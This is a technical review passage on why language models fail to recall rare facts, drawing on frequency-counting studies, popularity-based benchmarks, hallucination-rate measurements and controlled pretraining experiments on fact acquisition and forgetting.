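Larger models did better on rare facts, so Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on them. They plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of model size, using only the Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The points lay close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. They extended the line to the accuracy of people or of a strong specialised system, which gave a size of more than 10^18 parameters (weights). Their introduction, however, gives 10^15 as an example of the size required. They do not explain the thousandfold difference, though they note in an appendix that the required size varies with the models and question sets.

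Both figures are far outside the range of the data. The BLOOM models span a 300-fold range in size, and a quintillion parameters is almost six million times the size of the largest. The target was also demanding, because the people in the comparison could read the relevant text, while BLOOM had to answer without it.

The forecast also assumes that only model size changes. If a tenfold increase in size adds five points of accuracy, then any change in training that adds five points at every size reduces the required size tenfold. A few such changes would lower the forecast by orders of magnitude.

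Newer models recall rare facts better than older models of similar size. Gottesman and colleagues compared small open models on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about rare facts. The older Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-1B scored 8.7% and 10.4%, while the newer OLMo-2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B scored 13.9% and 14.9%. On the most frequent facts, scores rose from 66–67% to 73–74%, a much smaller relative gain.

Gottesman and colleagues trained their own models of different sizes on the same Wikipedia text. Going from 170 million to one billion weights improved accuracy on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but had little effect on rarer facts. These models are small, however, and Calderon and colleagues found that leading models have stored most of the rare Wikipedia facts they tested. The 2022 forecast describes what would have happened if developers had only enlarged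 BLOOM, and it is no longer a useful guide to the size a model needs.

### Entities that appear exactly once

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, looked at the extreme end of the tail. They searched the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2 for exact matches of entity names, then compared a head group of very frequent names with a tail group of names that appear exactly once. Another language model turned passages about these entities into questions with four options. Each OLMo 2 model answered every question 11 times, and its accuracy is the share of all those answers that were correct:

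| OLMo 2 model | Head entities | Entities seen once | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 86.5% | 53.6% | 32.9 |
| 13 billion weights | 87.7% | 60.9% | 26.8 |
| 32 billion weights | 92.2% | 68.2% | 24.0 |

The accuracy gap between head and tail questions narrows as the models grow, partly because accuracy on head questions has little room to rise. But the smallest model gets tail questions wrong 3.4 times as often as head questions, and the largest 4.1 times as often.

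OLMo 2's 68% on entities seen once and BLOOM's 25% on facts with around ten relevant documents come from different kinds of test. BLOOM had to produce the answer itself, whereas OLMo 2 chose from four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. Models can also beat chance by ruling out implausible options. Ye and colleagues tested the three models on events from after their release, which the models could not have read about, and kept only questions that none of them had ever answered correctly without options. With options, the smallest model still got 33–34% right and the largest 44%. Accuracy therefore rose by 10 or 11 points with model size, compared with 15 points for entities seen once. The gains can't be subtracted from each other because the questions differ, but some of the improvement on the tail may come from better guessing.

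The wrong options may also affect the result. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models prefer well-known options in multiple-choice tests, and that the correct option is often less popular than the wrong ones. It cautions that popularity is hard to separate from a question's difficulty and the plausibility of its answers. If the wrong options in Ye and colleagues' tail questions were better known than the right ones, this preference could account for some of the errors.

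Ye and colleagues argue that the models have stored many of the rare facts but fail to express them. They trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones from the model's internal activations. For entities seen once, the classifier gave correct answers an average score of 84% in the smallest model, whose own accuracy was 54%. They caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is an average score and the second is the share of answers the model got right.

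Another of their classifiers allows a fairer comparison because it picks one of the four options. For the smallest model, the classifier chose correctly on 76% of the tail questions, compared with 54% for the model itself. For the largest, the scores were 79% and 68%. This suggests that some stored knowledge fails to reach the output. But on one set of questions about events after the smallest model's release, the classifier scored 53% and the model 33%. The model can't have stored those facts, so the classifier must have picked up other clues, perhaps from the way the options were written. The gap between what the models store and what they express is therefore probably smaller than the difference in scores on the tail questions.

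### Two counting studies that don't test recall

Mozafari and colleagues tested whether models' popularity estimates come from their training text. For each of five types of entity, such as people and products, they drew 5,000 entities at random and kept the 200 mentioned most and the 200 mentioned least. They had two OLMo 3 models rate each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and, separately, pick the more popular of two entities. They then turned the pairwise choices into a ranking. For the larger model, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of mentions in the training data, slightly above the 0.76 for Wikipedia page views.

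The high figures are due in large part to how the entities were selected. Sorting the entities correctly into most-mentioned and least-mentioned halves, then ordering each half at random, would give a rank correlation of 0.75. Within the least-mentioned half, the larger model's ranking correlated only weakly with mentions (0.31), though better than page views did (0.10).

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow training exposure more closely than Wikipedia popularity. Their published correlations don't establish this, because they relate exposure to the judgments and to page views, but don't relate the judgments to page views. The study does show that mention counts are related to the models' judgments of how well known an entity is. It did not test the models on facts about these entities, so it can't show that low exposure leads to factual hallucination.

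In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found no clear effect of frequency, but they tested a different task, in which models answered questions from a supplied passage. They took 100 Wikipedia passages on famous topics, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten versions of each passage with invented names, dates and numbers in place of the real ones. All nine models did worse on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy, for example, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

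If familiarity with the real names caused this drop, it should be larger for passages whose names appear more often in the training data. For one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, Tighidet and colleagues correlated the drop for each passage with the logarithm of the average training count of its names. They found no clear relationship (correlation −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03).

This is compatible with the findings on recall, because the passage contained the information the model needed, so a model could do well without having stored anything about the topic. All the topics were famous, which leaves out rare ones, where recall is weakest. The average is also crude, because a single mention of a name like "United States" can outweigh every other name in the passage.

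The study has some bearing on competition, because models that got a question about an invented version wrong rarely gave the answer from the original passage. Across the nine models, such answers made up 1.0% to 3.2% of the errors on reasoning questions. The rates were about as low when the researchers kept the real names and changed only the dates and numbers. Familiar facts therefore seldom displaced those in the passage, though they may displace other facts more often when a model has no passage to read.

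### Confounds that counting cannot remove

Even a perfect count would leave out differences between exposures, so two facts with the same count can have quite different chances of being learned. Gottesman and colleagues tested a model with one billion weights every 20,000 training steps and found that it learned the most facts in the last stretch. Between tests, it also forgot roughly 5% of facts that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned roughly 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer. The model learned different kinds of facts, such as countries and religions, fastest at different stages. For facts with more than ten exposures, correct answers also correlated with text that named both entities outright instead of calling one "he" or "the 47th president".

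Real counts are also incomplete. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* notes that OLMo-2 models finish pretraining on a separate set of texts that the public search index for their corpus does not cover. An entity that appears once in such an index may have appeared again near the end of training.

How often a corpus mentions something also correlates with its real properties, which can make a guess look like knowledge. Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithm of a country's area and the logarithm of its number of mentions in the OLMo-2 corpus. A model that always picks the more frequently mentioned country as the larger one will often be right without knowing any areas.

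A correct answer to a simple question may reflect only an association between two words. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) describes models that learned new facts from narrative text. They could answer simple questions about these facts but did poorly when they had to reverse a fact or reason with it. TriviaQA consists largely of simple questions, so part of the rise in accuracy with document counts may come from models associating names that often appear together.

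These studies count only the right answer, which is the biggest obstacle to separating scarcity from competition. Australia probably appears in more documents with Sydney than with Canberra, so a model may name Sydney as the capital even if it has seen the right answer thousands of times. Another country may appear with its capital in as many documents as Australia does with Canberra, but have no such rival city. A count of documents containing the country and its capital would treat the two cases as equal. To tell them apart, researchers would also need to record the model's wrong answer and count how often it appears with the subject.

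## How rare facts fare in deployed models

Outsiders cannot search the text that GPT, Claude and Gemini were trained on. Companies that publish a model's weights, as Meta does with Llama, usually keep the training text private too. Researchers who test these models therefore rank facts by public signs of attention, such as page views, votes or citations.

### Page views and film votes

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) introduced PopQA, the best-known test set of this kind, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They turned about 14,000 facts from Wikidata, an open database, into questions and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Models were reliable only on popular subjects, so the researchers tried looking up facts only for the unpopular ones.

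For *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote 18,171 questions from Wikipedia-based data and databases of films, books and research papers. They ranked entities by measures of popularity, such as IMDb votes for films. The head contains the most popular entities, which together account for a third of all popularity. The torso accounts for the next third, and the tail for the rest. Of IMDb's 7.5 million titles, only 767 are in the head and 4,113 in the torso. Each question template produced equal numbers of head, torso and tail questions, so differences in wording can't explain differences in accuracy. GPT-4 answered 40.3% of head questions correctly, 33.4% of torso questions and 19.0% of tail questions.

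The relation's popularity had a less consistent effect than the subject's. On the Wikipedia-based questions, GPT-4 did better on common relations than on rare ones (42.9% against 36.8%), but ChatGPT did better on rare ones (22.3% against 18.6%).

Some of GPT-4's errors look like competition between a rare fact and a better-known one. Asked who wrote the 1996 novel *Choke*, it named Chuck Palahniuk instead of Stuart Woods. Palahniuk's later novel of the same title is much better known. Other errors look more like GPT-4 filling in a missing fact with a common answer. For example, it described TJ Singh, who worked in visual effects, as an actor.

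### A formula for model size and topic size

In a May 2026 study, Smith and colleagues estimated how much popularity matters compared with model size. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics form six groups of four, each ordered from broad to narrow. One group starts with education, which has 5.9 million works in OpenAlex, and ends with school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32. The models produced 8,913 references.

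SourceVerify searched for each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other indexes, and compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record. Matching details raised the score and contradictions lowered it. A language model then scored how well the reference fitted the topic. The product of the two scores is a quality score between 0 and 1. Human reviewers checked 288 references and found that SourceVerify had accepted no fakes but had failed to confirm 17 real papers. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the published agreement figures use only the other authors' ratings.

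For the 16 dense models, which use all their weights for every token, Smith and colleagues fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula gives these predictions for three model sizes:

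| Topic | 8 billion weights | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1.2 million works) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic improves quality about as much as doubling the size of the model.

The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42%, and topic size adds 18 points. Much of the rest comes from differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, a model of the same size, averaged 0.05.

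Smith and colleagues also report that the share of variance explained rises to 74–94% within single model families. These figures are hard to compare with the 60%, because each family contributes only three to six points, one per model. That suggests the fits use each model's average over all topics, which removes most of the variation between topics. Across all four families, model size alone explains 79% of the variance in such averages.

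### The signal-to-noise account

The formula follows loosely from the idea, described earlier, that a fact's signal must exceed the noise from overlapping facts. Facts overlap because a model stores more of them than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Two facts in random directions typically overlap by 1% with 10,000 dimensions and by 0.1% with a million.

If the frequencies of facts about a topic follow Zipf's law, the model can recall only the facts above a certain rank, where the signal exceeds the noise. A larger model reduces the noise and a larger topic strengthens the signal, so either one moves the cut-off further down the tail. Smith and colleagues assume that each effect is a power law, so the two effects multiply, and taking logarithms turns their product into the sum inside the formula. They chose the sigmoid because it conveniently keeps scores between 0 and 1,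 not because it follows from this account.

In this account, the noise comes from all the other stored facts at once. This can explain why models lose rare facts first, but not why a particular rival replaces them.

The least accurate models repeat themselves or fill in templates. SourceVerify could verify 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B produced. Eight of the model's nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

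DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study at 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion weights to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, although the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far above the 405 billion weights of the largest model used in the fit.

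### Why a count of works is not a count of exposures

Here, an exposure would be a text that gives a particular paper's details. A new article on malaria prevention increases the number of works on that topic, but it adds an exposure to an older paper only if it cites that paper. It also gives the model another reference to learn. If new papers never cited old ones, the number of works could grow a thousandfold without any reference becoming more common. Smith and colleagues therefore assume that a reference's frequency grows more slowly than the number of works, but they can't check this without the training text.

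The models could also choose which papers to name. Health has 8.5 million works, so a model can name ten of the most famous papers in medicine, but it has far fewer papers to choose from on rural school dropout. A model could therefore do better on broad topics than on narrow ones even if it recalled equally famous papers equally well in both.

When the researchers checked only whether each title belonged to a real paper, the coefficient for topic size was 0.52, close to the original 0.46. Narrow topics might also lower the quality score because a real paper is less likely to fit them exactly, but this does not explain the effect of topic size.

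### Citation counts

A paper's citation count roughly indicates how often its details appear in training data, because every paper that cites it normally prints them. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those recalled by Llama 3.1 405B. This is consistent with larger models being able to recall rarer facts.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) looked at which parts of a reference a model gets right. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and checked the 100 results by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 did not exist. Among the real papers, the similarity between the generated reference and the true one rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75).

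Niimi finds that recall starts to improve markedly at around 90 citations, the midpoint of a fitted curve, and becomes nearly perfect from 1,248. The second number is only the lowest citation count among a group of nearly perfect references, so higher counts don't guarantee accurate recall. GPT-4.1 made mistakes on papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations.

Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citations increased. Co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for highly cited papers. Niimi's explanation is that many kinds of text mention a paper's title and first author, but few apart from reference lists give its page numbers, so even a famous paper can have details that rarely appear. Part of the pattern may also reflect how hard each item was to get right,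 since a list of co-authors counted as correct only if all the names the model gave matched.

The accuracy of the publication year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year in which the topic was popular. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, because it asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. Niimi compares four of the faulty references with the real records. GPT-4.1 dated all four 2023, although the papers came out between 2020 and 2022.

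The error on the paper with 19,612 citations is an example of competition between well-known sources. GPT-4.1's citation had the author names from a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, but a title that sounds like a survey of the field. Several papers on the subject have similar titles, and Niimi thinks the model blended them.

### Countries and languages

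*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models on the same World Bank statistics, such as population, for different countries. Error rates were about 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. Because the questions were the same for every country, their wording can't explain the gap. The result fits the idea that training data contains less text about poorer countries, but the benchmark does not measure how much text about each country the models were trained on.

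Differences between languages are harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues tested only English and expect the relationship to shift for languages with far less training text. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a multiple-choice test in 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, with about 400 questions in each, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A low score in Yoruba could mean that the model lacks the facts or that it understands or reasons less well in Yoruba. Asking for the same fact in two languages would help separate these possibilities. A model that answers correctly in English but not in Yoruba has stored the fact, so scarcity of the fact itself doesn't explain the failure.

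### Questions about things that do not exist

An invented entity is the extreme case of a rare one because it never appears in the training text. For PhantomBench, released in June 2026, Jung and Gonen recombined pieces of real names and kept only the results that never occur in Dolma. They compared how often models declined to answer questions about these invented entities and about real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate for invented entities had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate for entities that occur at most 15 times in Dolma, but only 0.32 with the rate for those that occur at least 500 times. Invented names can therefore help predict which models will decline to answer questions about obscure subjects, but not which obscure facts those models know.

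Larger models did not always abstain more often. When asked to define invented terms, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model failed to abstain on 51% of them, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-weight model. In Smith and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 70B scored nearly twice as high as Llama 3.1 8B on real references. A larger model can therefore recall more facts and still be more likely to make things up.

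Abstaining does not always prevent false statements. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 responses in which models abstained and found that 11 contained false information about something related. For example, a model may say it doesn't know a term and then describe a similar one incorrectly.

### Not knowing and guessing

*Head-to-Tail* allowed models to answer "unsure", so it can show how guessing changes as facts become rarer:

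| | GPT-4, head | GPT-4, tail | Llama 2 70B, head | Llama 2 70B, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40.3% | 19.0% | 16.2% | 6.1% |
| Wrong | 23.3% | 15.9% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| Unsure or no answer | 36.4% | 65.1% | 53.5% | 55.3% |

Both models answered fewer questions about rare facts correctly, but GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers on them because it declined to answer far more often. Llama 2 declined about as often as it did for common facts and gave more wrong answers. Sun and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning explain why models respond so differently when they are uncertain.

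Recent models differ even more. In AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, models answer 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software without using tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. In late October 2026, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. The firm's article on Gemini 4 Carbon from the same month put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% at maximum effort. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59% at maximum effort, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

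These rates don't show how many of all the questions a model got wrong, but the test's net score makes it possible to work that out. As Artificial Analysis (2025) explained when it launched the test, a correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and an abstention counts as zero. The net score is therefore the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. For three models, the published scores from late October imply roughly the following (the rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding):

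| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model in the October results, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon.

Changes between model versions also suggest that a model's tendency to guess can vary separately from its knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. These figures come from an earlier version of the test, before the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so they can't be compared directly with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In another earlier set of results, Artificial Analysis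 found the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B. That model has only about a billion weights, so its low rate is unlikely to come from greater knowledge than other models have.

However, the rate includes errors that aren't guesses, since a model that has learned a false association may give a wrong answer with high confidence. The models are also judged on different questions, because each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly. A model that answers more questions correctly is left with a harder set, on which it may be better or worse at detecting that it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis does not sort the questions by how common the facts are, so the scores can't show whether a model guesses more on rare facts than on common ones.

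### What tests of closed models cannot establish

Popularity may predict accuracy without causing it. Famous people are written about more often and in more varied ways, and some facts about them are easier to infer. Comparing successive models doesn't isolate the cause either, since developers change the size, the data and the later training at the same time. Smith and colleagues could not place closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the curve because they did not know how many weights those models have.

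Public measures of attention, such as page views, also don't account for differences in training data between models. If one company includes ten copies of an encyclopedia and another includes one, the first model is exposed to each article ten times as often, but the article's page views are the same for both. An apparent difference in how well two models learn may therefore come partly from their training data.

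Such tests also can't reliably distinguish scarcity from competition. GPT-4 may have named Palahniuk because it never learned about Woods's *Choke*, or because it learned about both books and defaulted to the better-known one. An outsider can rephrase the question, and a correct answer to any version would show that the fact is stored. But if every version fails, the fact may still be in the weights, and nobody outside OpenAI can remove Palahniuk from the training text to see whether the answer changes. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether frequency causes recall would require controlled pretraining experiments that vary how often a concept appears while keeping model size fixed.

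## Experiments that control how often a model sees a fact

To test whether frequency itself causes recall, researchers invent facts and choose how many times a model sees each one. The model can't have seen an invented fact before, so the count is exact. Rare facts on the web might also be harder to learn or guess than common ones. In these experiments the rare facts are no harder than the rest, because the researchers choose arbitrarily which facts to make rare.

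### Two designs

Some researchers resume pretraining a partly trained model on its original data and swap in invented passages at chosen steps. Everything else matches ordinary pretraining, but these runs are expensive, which limits how many conditions researchers can test.

Other researchers train a small model from scratch on biographies of invented people. A program picks each person's birth date, birthplace, university and employer at random and inserts them into sentence templates. In *Physics of Language Models*, by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), one person is Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996. Because the date is random, a model that gets it right has almost certainly stored it. Training takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it while varying the number of people, how often each biography appears, and the model's size. But the biographies lack the variety of web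 text, so several studies mix them with web pages.

### What one exposure does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages into the pretraining of two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion weights. They started from versions that had read about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. GPT-4 wrote 120 passages on subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars, and each passage followed one of three schedules:

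- The model read the same passage ten times, once every 100 training steps.
- It read ten differently worded versions, also 100 steps apart.
- It read the passage once.

After every training step, they measured the log-probability the model assigned to the final words of test sentences. Some sentences were copied from the passage, some paraphrased it, and completing others required combining several of its facts.

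The log-probability of the right words rose after each exposure and then fell again. The rise took up to 50 steps, because the training procedure spreads the effect of each batch of text over the steps that follow. Only part of each gain was lost before the next exposure added to it, so a model learns a fact through small gains that accumulate.

The larger model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, but a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that extra data helps by repeating a wider range of facts often enough to be learned, not by making the model learn faster.

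To describe the forgetting, let R(t) be the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak. Then:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For the seven-billion-parameter model at 500 billion training tokens, a was 0.25 for sentences it had been shown verbatim ten times. The model therefore lost a quarter of the original gain with every tenfold increase in elapsed time. On the fitted line, about 60% of the gain remains after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000.

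Repeating a passage verbatim produced larger jumps than rewording it, but the model also forgot it faster, so both schedules ended at about the same level. The forgetting rate a was 0.25 for verbatim passages and 0.21 for reworded ones. Chang and colleagues suggest this faster forgetting is one reason why removing duplicates from training data helps. But in the one-billion-weight model at the same stage, reworded passages faded slightly faster. When the researchers trained the larger model with smaller batches and a constant learning rate, the two schedules hardly differed.

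### The learnability threshold

If forgetting continues along the fitted line, the seven-billion-weight model at 500 billion tokens would lose the whole gain after about 90 billion to 230 billion more tokens, for sentences that repeat or paraphrase the passage. If a fact appears less often than that, the model would lose each gain before seeing the fact again. Chang and colleagues hypothesise that it would then never learn the fact, however long it trains, and call this limit the learnability threshold. With a threshold of 100 billion tokens, a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens would not learn a fact that appeared fewer than about 15 times at even intervals.

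The experiment doesn't test this prediction. The researchers followed the forgetting for roughly 1,500 steps, or six billion tokens, so the threshold comes from extending the line more than ten times beyond the data. The forgetting could level off before then. They also measured probabilities rather than answers, so they did not observe a model failing to state a fact because its exposures were too far apart. The OLMo 2 models that Ye and colleagues tested also seemed to do somewhat better than guessing on entities that appear once in the searchable corpus, which would be unexpected if the threshold were strict.

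The threshold also depends on how developers train the model. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure had a larger effect, but the estimated threshold fell to two or three billion tokens. They also expect the threshold to vary between facts, depending on how many similar or conflicting facts the data contain.

### Why exposures are not all equal

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) varied the number of contexts in which a fact appears. They represented facts as 100 pairs of tokens and placed each pair in sequences of filler generated from ten templates. During training, a pair could appear in anywhere from one to nine templates. They then gave a very small transformer the first half of a sequence, which included the first token of a pair, and checked whether it produced the second token.

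More variety slowed learning in the templates where the model had already seen the pair. But with too little variety, the model could fail to recall the pair in any other template, and for some kinds of template no amount of further training fixed this. Intermediate variety worked best in short training runs, and high variety worked best in long ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li describe a similar problem with biographies. If a model always sees the same text about a person, it can memorize the text word for word and still be almost unable to answer questions about the person. Varying the wording reduces the amount a model stores only slightly, if at all. Models trained on 40 rewritten versions of each biography stored nearly as much as models trained on freshly generated ones.

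The language of an exposure matters even more. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added 2,048 invented facts to English and Arabic web text, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language. They tested recall with multiple-choice questions and estimated how much each exposure raised accuracy. In a model with 360 million weights, an exposure in the other language raised accuracy 0.9% as much as an exposure in the language of the question, so a fact would need about 110 exposures in Arabic to match one in English when the question is in English. In a model with seven billion weights, an exposure in the other language had 5.9% of the effect.

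Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. Seeing a fact in one copy did not measurably help the models answer questions about it in the other. Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent knowledge from transferring, even when grammar and culture are the same. This means that a fact a model sees often in one language can still be effectively rare in another.

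### A plateau before recall begins

A model trained from scratch needs time before it can learn any individual facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million weights only on biographies of 64,000 invented people. They tested it on each person using wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not answer by repeating a memorised sentence.

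The model quickly learned general statistics, such as which values can follow "was born in". Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible with these statistics and no information about any individual. It began to learn about individual people only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model develops the circuits it needs for recall. To predict a birthplace, it has to use a part of the network called attention to carry information from the person's name to the point just before the city. Until attention links these two positions, training on a wrong prediction mostly changes how the model handles irrelevant words. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new model with attention patterns copied from one that was past its plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

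They then made some people more common than others, using a Zipf-like distribution in which everyone is equally common when the exponent α is 0. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. Frequent repetition of a few people helps the model develop its recall circuits, which then work for everyone else. With more skew, the plateau grew longer again, probably because the model was memorising the few most common people.

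After the plateau, skew slows learning because the rare people take longest to learn. In one run, each of 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as each of 120,000 other people. The settings imply about 89 biographies of each celebrity and 11 of each other person. The model learned the celebrities' details but got only about half of the other people's details right.

The best distribution therefore depends on the length of training. When training is short or the population is large, the plateau takes up much of the run, and a skewed distribution leaves the model with more knowledge. In longer runs, a more even distribution does better. Changing the distribution partway through can combine the advantages of both. A model trained first on a subset of people and then on all 128,000 reached 94.9% accuracy. A model trained on only 83,000 people for the entire run learned nearly everything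 about them, but that is only 63.3% of the details for all 128,000, so the gain did not come simply from training on fewer people.

### People the model has never seen

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Soon after the plateau, the model began to put too much probability on particular wrong answers, when it should have spread its probability over all possible birthplaces. Its predictions became worse than those of a model that had learned only the general statistics. These confident errors appeared while the model was learning facts about the people in its training data. The model was still less confident about people it had not seen than about those it had, so it had some internal sign that it lacked the answer, although nothing in its training taught it to abstain.

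When the researchers continued training the model only on biographies of people missing from the earlier data, it lost much of its knowledge of the original 64,000 people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The more new people they added, the more it forgot. Mixing in old biographies helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial forgetting.

The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, which suggests that the damage occurred in the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store associations between names and details. A tiny network with no attention showed the same behaviour. But further training on rare people whom the model had already seen did not cause this collapse. In the celebrity experiment, this training raised accuracy on the 120,000 less common people from about 50% to nearly 70%.

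### How many facts a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to specify a fact. A birth date in their data is one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits, and all the facts about one person take about 50 bits. They trained models of different sizes on data about up to 20 million people and estimated the least information each model must have stored to predict as well as it did.

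| Exposures per fact | Storage per weight | People a model with 100 million weights can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 2 bits | about 4 million |
| 100 | about 1 bit | about 2 million |

The last column is a rough calculation from their figures. The result at 1,000 exposures held for nearly every design they tried. But at 100 exposures, GPT-2-style models stored about 1.3 times as much as Llama-style ones, because the Llama design has a component that takes longer to train. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models.

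By this measure, large models probably have enough capacity to learn rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with seven billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. But it would need to see each fact about 1,000 times, and most rare facts appear far fewer than 100 times in the training data.

The rest of the training data also affects how well a model learns a fact. In another experiment, one eighth of the training text described people whom the model saw 100 times each. The other seven eighths was extra text about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, nearly all of whom appeared once or not at all. Adding the extra text reduced the amount the model stored about the first group by a factor of 20. Even when the model saw each person in that group 1,000 times, it stored 1.3 times less about them than it had from 100 exposures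 without the extra text.

When the extra text instead repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, it did no harm. This does not fit well with the idea that famous facts crowd rare ones out of a model's memory. In this experiment, the harm came from many one-off facts that the model could not learn anyway. However, the researchers lengthened training so that the useful facts kept their 100 exposures. With a fixed amount of training, repeating famous facts would have left fewer exposures for the rest.

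### When a fact is worth storing

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model can learn almost nothing from a set of facts even when it has room to store them. They mixed invented biographies into web text and varied their share of the training data. A model with 410 million weights learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% or less of the data. When they made up 40%, its accuracy on the biographies was 80%.

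Longer training made little difference below the critical share. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters saw each of 320,000 people about 3,000 times and still learned almost nothing about them. The same model reached 60% accuracy when the share was larger, so it had enough capacity.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model with limited storage lowers its loss most by spending each bit where it saves the most. A bit spent on a fact saves an amount proportional to how often the fact comes up. A bit spent on the general patterns of web text also lowers the loss, but by less and less as the model grows, because larger models have already captured the most useful patterns. A fact is worth storing only if it comes up often enough to beat the next best use of the space. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as M^−α, the minimum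 frequency is:

threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies that appeared with very unequal frequencies. For each model, they found the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 1.15, close to the 1.28 that the formula predicts. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Published models such as Llama 2 and Gemma 2 showed a similar pattern on PopQA, with Wikipedia page views used as a proxy for frequency.

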